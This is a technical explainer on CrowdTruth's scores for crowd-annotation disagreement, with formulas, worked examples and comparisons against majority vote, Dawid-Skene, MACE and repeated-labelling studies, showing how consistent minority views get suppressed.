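CrowdTruth first converts each answer into an annotation vector, a list of 0s and 1s with one position for each possible label. The medical task needs 14 positions, for the 12 relations, "none" and "other". Someone who ticks "treats" and "prevents" gets a 1 in those two positions and a 0 in the other 12. An item's vector is the sum of the vectors of everyone who labelled it, so it shows the number of votes for each label.

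The medical task is closed, meaning annotators choose from a fixed list. In an open-ended task, they supply their own answers, such as keywords for a sound, so the list of labels is unknown until everyone has answered. The list also differs from item to item.

Researchers also have to decide which open-ended answers mean the same thing, or synonyms will count as disagreement. In *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) did this for keywords describing sounds by correcting the spelling, reducing words to their stems and grouping similar keywords with word2vec, which represents words used in similar contexts as similar lists of numbers. They also had annotators highlight the words in news sentences that described events. The researchers removed very common words such as "the" and split the highlighted phrases into single words, so two people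 who highlighted overlapping phrases would count as partly agreeing. An earlier project fitted place names into a fixed hierarchy of continents, countries and cities, which gave every item the same set of labels.

Merging answers too freely can hide real differences in interpretation. In the sound task, one annotator heard a balloon popping where another heard a gunshot. Both are reasonable interpretations of a short bang. Word2vec adds to this risk because it can place opposites such as "loud" and "quiet" close together, since they occur in similar contexts.

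### Versions 1.0 and 1.1

*CrowdTruth* (Inel, Khamkham and colleagues, 2014) sets out version 1.0 of the scores. The most important one measures how clearly an item expresses a label, using cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. For vectors without negative numbers, the cosine is 1 if they have the same proportions and 0 if they have no labels in common.

The unit-annotation score (UAS) in this version is the cosine between the item's vector and a vector containing only the label in question. This works out as the number of votes for the label divided by the square root of the sum of all the squared vote counts:

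UAS(u, a) = Vᵤ(a) / √(Σ_b Vᵤ(b)²)

Here Vᵤ(a) is the number of votes for label a on item u, and b runs through all the labels.

Version 1.1 extended the scores to open-ended tasks, and its paper includes an example in which ten annotators describe a sound. After similar keywords have been merged, the squared vote counts add up to 9 + 4 + 25 + 1 + 1 = 40, so each label's votes are divided by √40 = 6.32:

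| | Dog barking | Walking | Animal | Echo | Loud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine UAS | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Share of annotators | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Majority vote | no | no | yes | no | no |

(The paper truncates decimals instead of rounding, so it prints 0.31 for "walking" and 0.15 for "echo" and "loud".) Majority vote keeps only "animal", which exactly half the annotators chose, just enough to qualify. It discards "dog barking", although a barking dog is an animal and the label is more informative because it is more specific. The cosine scores keep all five labels and their order.

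Version 2.0 still has a score called UAS, but calculates it as a weighted share of the annotators instead of a cosine. If all ten annotators of the sound had equal weight, the version 2.0 scores would be the shares in the table. The cosine measures how much a label dominates the other labels, whatever proportion of people chose it. If the ten people had entered twice as many keywords in the same proportions, all ten would have chosen "animal", raising its share from 0.5 to 1, but its cosine would have stayed at 0.79. A cutoff chosen for one version therefore cannot be reused for the other. For example, a cutoff of 0.4 would keep "dog barking" in version 1.1 but not in version 2.0.

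Version 1.0 also gives each item a clarity score, which is the highest cosine of any label. Aroyo and Welty's 2015 article prints the votes for 20 sentences. One has 13 votes for "symptom" and none for anything else, so its clarity is 1. Another has four votes for "other", three for "none", two each for "causes" and "symptom", and one for "associated with". Its clarity is 4/√34 = 0.69, although the article gives 0.61, which does not match the printed votes. This is a high score for a sentence whose most popular label received only a third of the votes. A sentence that divided people equally between two labels would get 0.71, so a score near 0.7 does not show that most annotators chose the same label.

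Two scores in version 1.0 compare each annotator with the others. One is the average cosine distance between the annotator's vectors and the combined vectors of everyone else who labelled the same items. The other is 1 minus the annotator's average kappa with each of the other annotators. Inel and colleagues wanted both because there may be "communities of thought" whose members disagree with most annotators but agree with each other. They also counted how many labels each annotator ticked per item, because an annotator who ticks nearly every label will always overlap with others.

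For labels, version 1.0 measures how much more likely one label is to appear on an item when another label does. A high value suggests that people confuse the two, or that their meanings overlap. Unlike this measure, the version 2.0 label score accounts for careless annotators and unclear items, but it does not show which label people confuse with the one being scored. To fix its label set, a team would still need the version 1.0 measure or a table of which labels occur together.

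The main weakness of the early versions is that they calculate most scores without accounting for the others. In 2015, Aroyo and Welty removed the least clear sentences before scoring annotators, so that nobody would be penalised for being given unclear sentences. But a careless annotator's answers could make a sentence look unclear.

### The formulas of version 2.0

*CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) addressed this problem by making the scores for annotators, items and labels depend on each other. An annotator's score drops less for disagreeing about an unclear item, and an item's score drops less when the annotator who disagrees rarely agrees with anyone. All the scores run from 0 to 1 and measure agreement, although their names refer to quality.

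In the formulas below, Vᵢᵤ is the annotation vector of annotator i for item u. Vᵢᵤ(a) is its entry for label a, which is 1 if the annotator chose that label and 0 otherwise. Vᵤ is the item's vector, the sum of all its annotation vectors.

**Weighted cosine.** This measures the similarity of two vectors x and y, with each label weighted by its annotation quality score (AQS):

Wcos(x, y) = Σₐ AQS(a) x(a) y(a) / √(Σₐ AQS(a) x(a)² × Σₐ AQS(a) y(a)²)

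Suppose one annotator ticks "treats" and another ticks both "treats" and "prevents". If the labels have equal weight, the cosine between their answers is 1/√2 = 0.71. If "treats" has an AQS of 0.8 and "prevents" has an AQS of 0.4, the cosine rises to 0.82, because the label they disagree about counts for less.

In single-choice tasks, the AQS weights make no difference when CrowdTruth compares two annotators directly, because the cosine is 1 if their labels match and 0 if they do not. Disagreement over an unclear label therefore counts as much as disagreement over a clear one.

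**Unit quality score (UQS).** An item's score is the average weighted cosine between all pairs of annotators who labelled it. Each pair is weighted by the product of the two people's worker quality scores (WQS):

UQS(u) = Σᵢⱼ Wcos(Vᵢᵤ, Vⱼᵤ) WQS(i) WQS(j) / Σᵢⱼ WQS(i) WQS(j)

The sums cover pairs of different annotators. A low UQS suggests that people who usually agree with others disagree about this item.

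**Worker-worker agreement (WWA).** This is an annotator's average similarity to every other individual who labelled the same items. It gives more weight to other annotators with a high WQS and to items with a high UQS:

WWA(i) = Σⱼᵤ Wcos(Vᵢᵤ, Vⱼᵤ) WQS(j) UQS(u) / Σⱼᵤ WQS(j) UQS(u)

**Worker-unit agreement (WUA).** This compares the annotator with the rest of the group as a whole. The annotator's own votes are first subtracted from the item's vector, so that people do not get credit for agreeing with themselves:

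WUA(i) = Σᵤ Wcos(Vᵢᵤ, Vᵤ − Vᵢᵤ) UQS(u) / Σᵤ UQS(u)

**Worker quality score (WQS).** An annotator's overall score is the product of the two agreement scores:

WQS(i) = WUA(i) × WWA(i)

The WQS is the product of two factors that are each at most 1, so it can be much lower than either. An annotator who scores 0.6 on both gets a WQS of 0.36, which does not mean that they agreed with others 36% of the time.

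**Annotation quality score (AQS).** A label's score starts from a conditional probability. When annotator j gives an item label a, how likely is annotator i to give it the same label? The calculation uses the items that both people labelled and gives clearer items more weight:

Pₐ(i|j) = Σᵤ UQS(u) Vᵢᵤ(a) Vⱼᵤ(a) / Σᵤ UQS(u) Vⱼᵤ(a)

The formula printed in the paper has two slips. It uses s in place of u for the item in the numerator, and r in place of a for the label in the denominator. The version above corrects both. The AQS is the average of these probabilities over all ordered pairs of different annotators, weighted by their scores:

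AQS(a) = Σᵢⱼ WQS(i) WQS(j) Pₐ(i|j) / Σᵢⱼ WQS(i) WQS(j)

A high AQS means that when one person uses a label, others usually use it on the same item. Like percent agreement, AQS is not corrected for chance, so a rare label with a low AQS may be no harder to understand than a common label with a high one. In open-ended tasks the labels differ between items, so CrowdTruth sets every AQS to 1 instead of calculating it.

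**Unit-annotation score (UAS).** The last score is the share of annotators who gave an item a particular label, weighted by their WQS:

UAS(u, a) = Σᵢ WQS(i) Vᵢᵤ(a) / Σᵢ WQS(i)

If all annotators have the same WQS, this is the ordinary response distribution. When people can choose several labels, the scores for one item can add up to more than 1.

### Repeated updating

The item, annotator and label scores cannot be calculated in a single pass, because each depends on the others. CrowdTruth starts by setting them all to 1, so the first round produces unweighted averages. The next round uses those results as weights. In the paper, this process repeats until the sum of all the changes between two rounds falls below a chosen threshold. The other scores do not depend on UAS, so it only needs to be calculated at the end.

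The researchers' published code, viewable on the code-inspection site Scrutinizer, differs from the paper in a few details. It stops when the largest single change is below 0.001. From the second round onwards, it weights the votes in the item's vector by WQS when calculating WUA, while the paper's formula counts everyone's votes equally. For AQS, it skips any pair in which annotator j never used the label, which would make the formula divide zero by zero. Anyone reporting CrowdTruth scores should say whether they used the code or the printed formulas.

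### A worked example

Suppose four annotators label three sentences, using the relations "treats", "prevents" and "causes". The sentences are the two about typhus and one stating that vitamin C prevents influenza. The answers are invented. Dan is careless and ticks "causes" every time without reading:

| Sentence | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-line treatment | treats | treats | treats | causes |
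| Vitamin C | prevents | prevents | prevents | causes |
| DDT | treats | treats, prevents | prevents | causes |

In the first round all weights are 1. The four annotators form six pairs. For the first-line sentence, the three pairs without Dan agree completely and the three with Dan do not agree at all, so UQS = 3/6 = 0.50. The vitamin C sentence gets the same score. For the DDT sentence, Ben partly overlaps with Ada and with Cleo (cosine 0.71 each), and no other pair overlaps, so UQS = 1.41/6 = 0.24.

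Ada's WWA is the average of nine scores, which come from comparing her with each of three other people on three sentences. She agrees with Ben and Cleo on the first two sentences, which gives four scores of 1, and her labels partly overlap with Ben's on the third, which gives 0.71. The total is 4.71, so her WWA is 4.71/9 = 0.52.

On the first-line sentence, the others cast two votes for "treats" and one for "causes", so Ada's cosine is 2/√5 = 0.89. Her cosine on the vitamin C sentence is the same. On the DDT sentence, the others cast one vote for "treats", two for "prevents" and one for "causes", so her cosine is 1/√6 = 0.41. Her WUA is the average of the three, 0.73, and her WQS is 0.52 × 0.73 = 0.38. Cleo's WQS is also 0.38, Ben's is 0.52, and Dan's is 0 because he agrees with nobody.

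The AQS of "treats" is the average of nine probabilities. Cleo used the label once, for a sentence where Ada and Ben also chose it but Dan did not, which gives 1, 1 and 0. Ada used it twice. Ben chose it both times, Cleo once and Dan never, which gives 1, 0.5 and 0. Ben's two uses give the same figures. Dan never used "treats", so he adds none. The nine probabilities add up to 5, so the AQS is 5/9 = 0.56. "Prevents" gets the same score, and "causes" gets 0.

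The second round uses these scores as weights. Dan's answers no longer count, so the first two sentences rise to a UQS of 1. Ada, Ben and Cleo still differ over the DDT sentence, and it rises only to 0.52. After about six rounds the scores have settled:

| Score | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| UQS, first-line and vitamin C sentences | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| UQS, DDT sentence | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
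| WQS, Ada and Cleo | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| WQS, Ben | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| WQS, Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AQS, "treats" and "prevents" | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| AQS, "causes" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures follow the paper's formulas. With the code's version of WUA, the final score for Ada and Cleo is 0.79 instead of 0.78.

For the DDT sentence, weighting raises "treats" and "prevents" from a share of 0.5 each to a final UAS of 0.69 each, and lowers "causes" from 0.25 to 0. For the first-line sentence, it raises "treats" from 0.75 to 1.

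After one round of the calculation, the first two sentences looked disputed and the DDT sentence even more so. By the end, as the designers intended, only the DDT sentence has a low UQS, and its UAS shows which two interpretations people preferred.

An item can have a UQS of 1 even when annotators disagree, as the first-line sentence did when one person in four rejected the majority's answer. The library's own tests, also on Scrutinizer, require that when one person in a panel of three to ten dissents on a single item, the dissenter gets a WQS of 0 and the item gets a UQS of 1. Publishing the unweighted vote counts alongside the UQS is therefore safer.

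Ben ticked both plausible labels for the DDT sentence, which gave him overlap with both Ada and Cleo, so his high WQS does not show that he was more careful than they were. Dan's score of 0 does not prove that he was careless, because he would have received the same score if he had read every sentence closely and had reasons for his answers. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) found that removing people with low WQS can remove genuine dissenters.

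None of the sentences expressed "causes", and the only person who used the label was not reading them, so its AQS of 0 does not indicate whether the relation is hard to understand. A label score is informative only if the dataset includes items to which the label plausibly applies.

Weighting does not always lower a careless annotator's score. Suppose the vitamin C sentence is replaced by one stating that fever causes dizziness, and everyone ticks "causes". Dan now agrees with the others, by luck, on one sentence in three, so in the first round his WWA and WUA are both 1/3 and his WQS is 0.11. His WQS rises to 0.33 in the second round and then settles at about 0.22, twice its starting value. It rises because his wrong answers lower the UQS of the other two sentences, which then count for less in his own score. The effect is large here because Dan is a quarter of the panel. With 15 annotators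 per sentence, one person's answers would affect the UQS much less.

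## How well CrowdTruth scores work in tests

In published tests, using CrowdTruth scores to choose labels was more accurate than majority vote, partly because researchers used a more lenient cutoff for the scores. For identifying items with several valid interpretations, the scores worked about as well as simple vote shares. They worked least well for judging annotators, because the formulas give very low scores to people who share a minority interpretation.

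### Four labelling tasks

Much of the evidence for the method comes from *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, in which Dumitrache and colleagues compared version 1.1 of the scores with majority vote. The comparison covered the medical, news and sound tasks described earlier, and a fourth in which annotators matched tweets to news events. The researchers used each method to decide whether each candidate label applied to each item.

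The study measured success with the F1 score. This combines precision P, the share of accepted labels that are correct, with recall R, the share of correct labels that the method accepts:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Task | Items | Annotators per item | F1, CrowdTruth | F1, majority vote | F1, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical relations | 975 | 15 | 0.908 | 0.847 | 0.895 |
| Tweets | 3,019 | 7 | 0.955 | 0.932 | – |
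| News events | 200 | 15 | 0.956 | 0.544 | 0.963 |
| Sounds | 284 | 10 | 0.843 | 0.258 | 0.450 |

CrowdTruth outperformed majority vote by a statistically significant margin in all four tasks, and its medical and news results did not differ significantly from the experts'. The medical results cover only "causes" and "treats", the two relations with expert labels. The "experts" for the sounds were the people who uploaded them, and they supplied few keywords.

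Majority vote did badly on the open-ended tasks because people rarely gave the same answer. In the news task, 98.5% of the words it accepted were correct, but it found only 37.5% of the event words. Using one randomly chosen annotator for each sentence worked slightly better, with an F1 of 0.554.

CrowdTruth's F1 stopped improving at about five annotators per tweet, eight per medical sentence and ten per news sentence, and was still rising at ten per sound. In an earlier experiment, Aroyo and Welty needed at least 15 annotators per sentence for the overall distribution of votes across relations to stabilise. A panel large enough to choose labels may therefore be too small to show how annotators disagree.

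### A tuned cutoff against a fixed one

Researchers need a cutoff to turn a unit-annotation score (UAS) into a yes or no. Dumitrache and colleagues tried a range of cutoffs for each task and reported the one with the highest F1. These cutoffs were 0.6 for medical relations, 0.4 for tweets, 0.05 for news and 0.1 for sounds. They were chosen using the same correct answers used to evaluate the method. Majority vote always accepted labels chosen by at least half the annotators, or the most popular label if none reached half.

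The study did not test plain vote share with a tuned cutoff, which might have done just as well. Version 1.1 calculates the UAS from vote counts alone, so it ranks each item's labels in the same order as vote share does. Suppose 15 people label a sentence, with seven choosing "treats", four "prevents" and four "none". The UAS of "treats" is 7/√(49 + 16 + 16) = 0.78, well above the medical cutoff. Its vote share is 0.47, so a rule requiring more than half the votes would reject it. A vote-share cutoff of 0.45 would accept it, with no need to calculate cosines.

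 The spam filter does not explain CrowdTruth's lead either, because the researchers removed the same annotators before taking majority votes.

On the open-ended tasks, the best cutoffs were so low that they accepted most answers. In the sound task, the researchers counted every keyword as correct unless it came from an annotator they had removed as a spammer. Accepting all the remaining keywords would therefore have given perfect precision and at least as much recall as CrowdTruth's cutoff. Requiring a majority is clearly a mistake when people type their own keywords, but this result provides little evidence for the cosine formula.

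### Who decided the correct answers

The study treated an answer as correct when the crowd and the experts agreed on it, and one of the paper's authors relabelled the cases where they differed. When the researchers used only the expert labels as correct answers, CrowdTruth's advantage on medical sentences almost disappeared, although it stayed ahead on news and sounds.

The expert labels also had faults, since only one medical student had labelled each sentence. One sentence describes epidermal nevus syndrome as a disorder characterised by distinctive skin lesions. The student saw no causal relation, the crowd's score for "causes" was 0.98, and the author agreed with the crowd. Another text is just a title comparing two drugs "in pulmonary embolism". The student marked "treats", the crowd's score was 0.365, and the author rejected the label. A reader who knows why doctors give these drugs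 could reasonably agree with the student.

F1 also requires every label to be either right or wrong. Dumitrache and colleagues acknowledge that converting their scores to yes or no discards the information about ambiguity that they designed the scores to capture. The study therefore provides evidence that the scores can help choose labels, but much less evidence about whether they describe the range of interpretations.

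### Crowd and expert accuracy

Aroyo and Welty reported in 2015 that crowdworkers were about as accurate as medical experts, with overall scores of 0.81 and 0.79 across 12 relations. These overall scores match the simple averages of the 12 relation scores. The crowd's lead depends on one relation, "associated with", where it scored 0.87 and the experts 0.31. Without that relation, the experts lead by 0.84 to 0.80. The experts scored higher on seven of the 12 relations, including "symptom" (0.79 against 0.63).

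Experts often marked a relation they knew to be true even when the sentence did not state it. For a sentence about the physician who first identified the relationship between haemophilia and haemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease, experts chose "causes", while crowdworkers read it more literally and chose no relation. The literal answer is better for teaching software how sentences express relations, but the experts' answer would be more useful in a database of medical facts. Accuracy in these tests therefore partly means reading sentences the way the researchers wanted.

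### Disagreement expected in advance

Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen (2020), in *Would you describe a leopard as yellow?*, tested more directly whether the scores can find legitimate disagreement. They asked people whether they agreed with statements linking a property to a thing, such as yellowness to leopards, and collected about ten answers per statement. The researchers labelled 154 of the statements themselves and marked where they expected the crowd to disagree for good reasons, such as a vague property or a word with two meanings, like "trumpeter" in a question about flying.

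They also devised a quality check that does not depend on agreement. Someone who says that flying is typical of penguins and also that penguins cannot possibly fly has contradicted themselves, whatever other people answered. The table shows how well each method reproduced the researchers' own labels:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, after removing annotators who often contradicted themselves | 0.88 |
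| UAS with a cutoff of 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Majority vote, after removing annotators with a low worker quality score (WQS) | 0.81 |
| Majority vote alone | 0.81 |

The paper's text gives 0.78 for majority vote alone and its table gives 0.81, but both indicate that filtering by WQS brought no improvement. The gap between 0.88 and 0.84 is less reliable because these are the best results from many combinations of settings, tested on 131 statements of which only 21 were true. A few statements could account for the difference.

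The researchers tested whether the scores could identify legitimate disagreement, using 41 statements on which they all expected such disagreement and 49 on which they all expected agreement. The unit quality score (UQS) had an accuracy of 0.68 for disagreement and a micro-F1 of 0.50. Plain proportional agreement did about as well, with 0.71 and 0.48. Proportional agreement also had the best micro-F1, 0.59, after the researchers removed contradictory answers.

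If the micro-F1 covers both kinds of statement, it equals the overall share classified correctly. UQS would then have classified 45 of the 90 statements correctly, fewer than the 49 that predicting agreement every time would get right. However, the researchers' expectations are an imperfect standard, because the researchers often disagreed about the main reason a statement would divide people.

Contradiction checks require a team to plan related questions and know which answers are incompatible. They can also flag people whose views are complicated or who changed their minds. But unlike WQS, they do not penalise someone just for holding an unpopular view.

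### Two dissenters in ten

A calculation shows how severe that penalty can be. Suppose ten annotators label many comments as toxic or harmless. Eight always agree with each other, and the other two always choose the opposite label. The majority labels half the comments toxic, so both labels are equally common overall.

In the first round of the version 2.0 formulas from Dumitrache and colleagues, each member of the majority agrees with seven of the nine other people, so their worker-worker agreement (WWA) is 7/9. The others cast seven votes for the same label and two against it, so their worker-unit agreement (WUA) is 7/√(7² + 2²). A dissenter agrees with one person in nine, and the others cast one vote for the dissenter's label and eight against it. The two scores are therefore

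WQS (majority) = 7/9 × 7/√53 = 0.748

WQS (dissenter) = 1/9 × 1/√65 = 0.0138

The dissenters' label had two votes in ten, a share of 0.20. Weighted by these scores, its UAS is

(2 × 0.0138) / (2 × 0.0138 + 8 × 0.748) = 0.0046

One round of weighting cuts the minority's share from a fifth of the panel to less than half of one percent of the total weight. A second round reduces the UAS to 0.00007. The published code on Scrutinizer gives the same first-round result, but then reduces the minority's share even faster because it uses a weighted version of WUA.

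The UQS also stops showing the split. It starts at 0.64, because 29 of the 45 annotator pairs agree, and rises to 0.99 in the second round.

Larger minorities disappear more slowly:

| Dissenters out of ten | Vote share | UAS after round 1 | UAS after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.042 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.186 | 0.067 |

Further rounds take even the four dissenters' label towards 0. Only an even split would survive.

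This result depends on the same people dissenting every time. If every comment split eight to two but everyone took equal turns dissenting, all ten annotators would have the same WQS and the minority label would keep its UAS of 0.20. The minority label's UAS also falls less when a group dissents less often. If the two annotators differ from the rest on one comment in five and everyone agrees on the others, their label's UAS on the disputed comments settles at about 0.16. If they differ on half, it settles at about 0.08. CrowdTruth can therefore preserve disagreement caused by an ambiguous sentence while suppressing disagreement between groups with consistently different standards.

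### Whether allies protect a dissenter

Aroyo and Welty anticipated this objection. They wrote that an annotator who consistently disagrees with the crowd and does not generally agree with any other annotator counts as low quality. Under that rule, the two dissenters should not count as low quality, because they agree with each other on every comment.

The formula does not follow the rule. WWA averages an annotator's agreement with all the others, so if one of nine others agrees perfectly, it rises only from 0 to 0.11. Multiplying it by WUA, which is also low, reduces the result further. Having more annotators who agree barely helps if the majority grows in proportion. In a panel of 100 that splits 80 to 20, each dissenter agrees perfectly with 19 others, but their label's UAS is still only 0.014 after the first round.

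A score based on how closely each annotator agrees with the most similar other annotator would match the stated rule better. But two careless people who both tick the first option every time would also score well, so a team would still need another way to check that people were paying attention.

### Agreement by chance

Under these formulas, an annotator who clicks at random can score higher than one who consistently disagrees with the majority. If someone who chooses between the two labels at random replaces one of the eight majority annotators, the random clicker has a WQS of 0.31 in the first round, while each dissenter has 0.03. In the second round the gap widens, with scores of 0.36 and 0.007.

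This happens because CrowdTruth does not correct cosine agreement for chance. Suppose two people choose one label each. One picks evenly at random among k labels, and the other picks label a with probability qₐ. Their expected agreement is

Σₐ (1/k) × qₐ = 1/k

because the probabilities qₐ add up to 1. A random clicker therefore has an expected agreement of 0.5 with anyone when there are two labels, and 0.1 when there are ten. A chance-corrected coefficient would put both at about 0.

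Random clickers score even higher on WUA. In a large crowd where everyone clicks at random, the votes spread evenly, and the cosine between one vote and an even spread over k labels is 1/√k. The first-round WQS is then about 1/(k√k), which is 0.35 with two labels and 0.03 with ten. A team that reuses a WQS cutoff on another task has to allow for the number of labels.

Chance correction would also help explain the dissenters' answers. They agree with the majority on none of the comments, when guessing would have produced agreement on half. This suggests that they consistently understand the labels differently, but WQS rates their work as the worst possible.

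### Dawid-Skene and MACE

Two older statistical models also estimate how reliable each annotator is, but they openly assume that every item has one true label. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published theirs in 1979. It gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often they choose each label when a given label is true. If πᵢ(g | j) is the probability that annotator i answers g when the true label is j, and pⱼ is how common label j is, then the probability that j is the true label of an item is proportional to

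pⱼ × Πᵢ πᵢ(gᵢ | j)

where gᵢ is annotator i's answer and Π multiplies over everyone who labelled the item. The method usually starts with majority-vote labels, uses them to estimate the confusion matrices, uses the matrices to re-estimate the labels, and repeats until the results settle.

In the eight-to-two example, Dawid-Skene estimates that the dissenters always give the wrong label, so it treats their "harmless" as evidence that a comment is toxic. All ten answers then support the majority's label, which gets a probability of 1. Unlike a single WQS, the confusion matrices still distinguish the dissenters from random clickers. The dissenters' matrices show that they reverse the labels consistently, whereas a random clicker's matrix would show each label about half the time.

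MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), from 2013, gives each annotator a competence score, which is the probability that they are trying on any given item. In the model, an annotator who is trying always gives the true label, and one who isn't draws a label at random from their own usual mix. The model doesn't allow for a careful annotator with a different view, so it would treat the two dissenters' answers as spam and give them competence scores close to 0.

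*Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (McCluskey, Enshaei and Hasan, 2021) compared CrowdTruth 2.0, Dawid-Skene and majority vote on simulated answers with known true labels, varying the number of annotators, labels and items. With less skilled annotators, CrowdTruth was significantly better than majority vote in 55 of 420 settings and Dawid-Skene in 59. With more skilled annotators, CrowdTruth was significantly better in only 3 of 70 settings and Dawid-Skene in 5. With panels of three less skilled annotators, CrowdTruth always gave exactly the same results as majority vote.

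CrowdTruth improved results mostly when there were five or seven labels, while Dawid-Skene did so mostly when there were two or three. The simulated annotators made mistakes independently and spread them evenly over the wrong labels, so no group shared an interpretation. Even in these favourable conditions, weighting annotators usually made no significant difference.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 annotators split into a majority of about 80% and a minority of about 20% who held different views. They varied how often the two groups disagreed over 500 items, each of which received five labels. As the groups disagreed more often, majority vote, Dawid-Skene, MACE and two related models still recovered the majority's labels but became less accurate for the minority's.

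NUTMEG, the researchers' own model, adapts MACE to estimate a separate true label for each group of annotators. It recovered most of the minority's labels, but it had the advantage of being given each annotator's group, and the simulation closely followed the model's assumptions. The study did not test CrowdTruth.

### Removing suspected spammers

Researchers also use annotator scores to decide whose answers to delete. In the four-task study, Dumitrache and colleagues marked people as spammers if their agreement scores fell outside one standard deviation for the task, and checked a sample by hand. They said they aimed to find people who constantly disagreed, "not to penalize disagreement with the majority".

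This rule would flag the two dissenters in the earlier example, who constantly disagree with most of the panel. Their agreement scores are exactly two standard deviations below the mean. More generally, if a panel contains two groups that always disagree with each other, the smaller group's scores are more than one standard deviation below the mean. A manual check might clear them, if the checker recognises their interpretation as reasonable.

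Aroyo and Welty wrote that their scores were more than 90% effective at identifying low-quality annotators. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the annotators were low-quality. If 15% were, a team that removed nobody would still have classified 85% of the annotators correctly.

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig and colleagues used that baseline to test WQS, MACE and average Cohen's kappa. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered met their requirements, one of which was that the dataset still include the answers of known spammers. In one dataset, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 survey questions about their own work.

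On the survey, no method classified annotators more accurately than removing nobody. On the harmful-language data, MACE and kappa beat that baseline when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, while CrowdTruth quickly fell below it. CrowdTruth also reduced the variety of labels the most and, on the harmful-language data, moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine annotators fastest. Fleisig and colleagues concluded that teams should remove fewer than 5% of annotators based on their labels.

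They explain that real spammers do not behave in the way these methods are designed to detect. Most were indistinguishable from genuine annotators, and those who stood out gave unusually repetitive answers. All three methods worked well on simulated spammers who answered at random, but CrowdTruth and kappa failed on those who always gave the most common answer. For example, if everyone else agrees that 80% of comments are harmless, someone who ticks "harmless" every time has a WWA and a WUA of 0.8 and a first-round WQS of 0.64, far above the 0.0138 of a careful dissenter in the earlier example.

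Two datasets provide only limited support for a general rule, and the original teams may have mislabelled some genuine annotators as spammers. But the results support using evidence from outside the labels, such as how long annotators spent or how they responded to questions with an obvious answer.

*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) still compares its model with the older methods Dawid-Skene and MACE, and with WAWA, which, like CrowdTruth, weights annotators by their agreement with others. It does not include CrowdTruth among its baselines for inferring labels.

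*Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) presents a dataset about how long everyday situations last and uses MACE to remove annotators. For each batch, the researchers deleted all the answers of the crowdworker with the lowest MACE competence and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha, repeating this until alpha reached 0.6. The final average alpha was 0.68.

An alpha obtained this way partly reflects the deletions. In the eight-to-two example, alpha is about 0.29 with all ten annotators. Deleting one dissenter raises it to 0.56, still short of the target. Deleting the other raises it to 1, so the dataset would pass the reliability check but no longer contain the minority's interpretation.

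## Telling ambiguity, error and differing views apart

Suppose five of ten annotators call a comment toxic and the other five call it harmless. The comment may be ambiguous, so that any of the ten could have chosen either label. The annotators may instead fall into two groups that firmly hold different standards, or all of them may have guessed. The response distribution and its entropy are the same in each case. Identifying the cause requires a different kind of evidence, because adding annotators would leave the split about even under all three explanations.

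### What a single answer hides

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem using a model adapted from survey research and psychological testing. In this model, an answer depends on how difficult the item is for everyone, the annotator's general habits (such as strictness), the annotator's stable interpretation of that item, and passing conditions such as tiredness. If many people label the same items once, a team can estimate difficulty and habits, because difficulty affects everyone who labels an item and habits affect everything a person labels. But a stable interpretation and passing tiredness each affect one person's answer to one item, so the team can't tell from a single answer which of them was responsible.

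A second answer from the same person helps. Suppose there are two labels, and annotator i would call the comment toxic with probability pᵢ on any given occasion. If these probabilities have mean p and variance v across annotators, the expected rates of agreement are

between two annotators: 1 − 2p(1 − p)

between one annotator's two answers: 1 − 2p(1 − p) + 2v

The difference, 2v, depends only on how much people's tendencies vary. For a population that splits evenly, the three explanations predict:

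| Explanation | Two people agree | One person repeats their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone finds the comment ambiguous | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two firm camps | 0.5 | 1 |
| Everyone guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Repeated labelling can therefore reveal the camps. It cannot separate ambiguity from guessing, which takes other evidence, such as contradiction checks.

### Asking the same people twice

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, propose measuring both kinds of agreement and reading them together. They call agreement between annotators "reliability" and an annotator's agreement with their own earlier answers "stability", and suggest an interpretation for each combination:

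| | Low agreement between annotators | High agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable answers** | Differing views | Straightforward item |
| **Unstable answers** | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work | Systematic error, or a change in values |

The bottom-right cell should contain few items. Since v cannot be negative, people should agree with themselves at least as often as with others, unless something changes between the two rounds. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that an event such as the #MeToo movement could shift a whole group's answers.

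They tested the idea on two social tasks, detecting offensive language and judging sentiment, and two linguistic ones, textual entailment and anaphora. In textual entailment, also called natural language inference (NLI), annotators decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the anaphora task, they decide whether an expression refers to something. For each task, the researchers chose 50 items on which earlier annotators had often disagreed. They asked crowdworkers in the United States to label these items twice, two weeks apart. Sixteen people completed both rounds of every task.

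| Task | Possible labels | Agreement between annotators | Agreement with own earlier answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 |
| Entailment | 3 | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 |
| Anaphora | 2 | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
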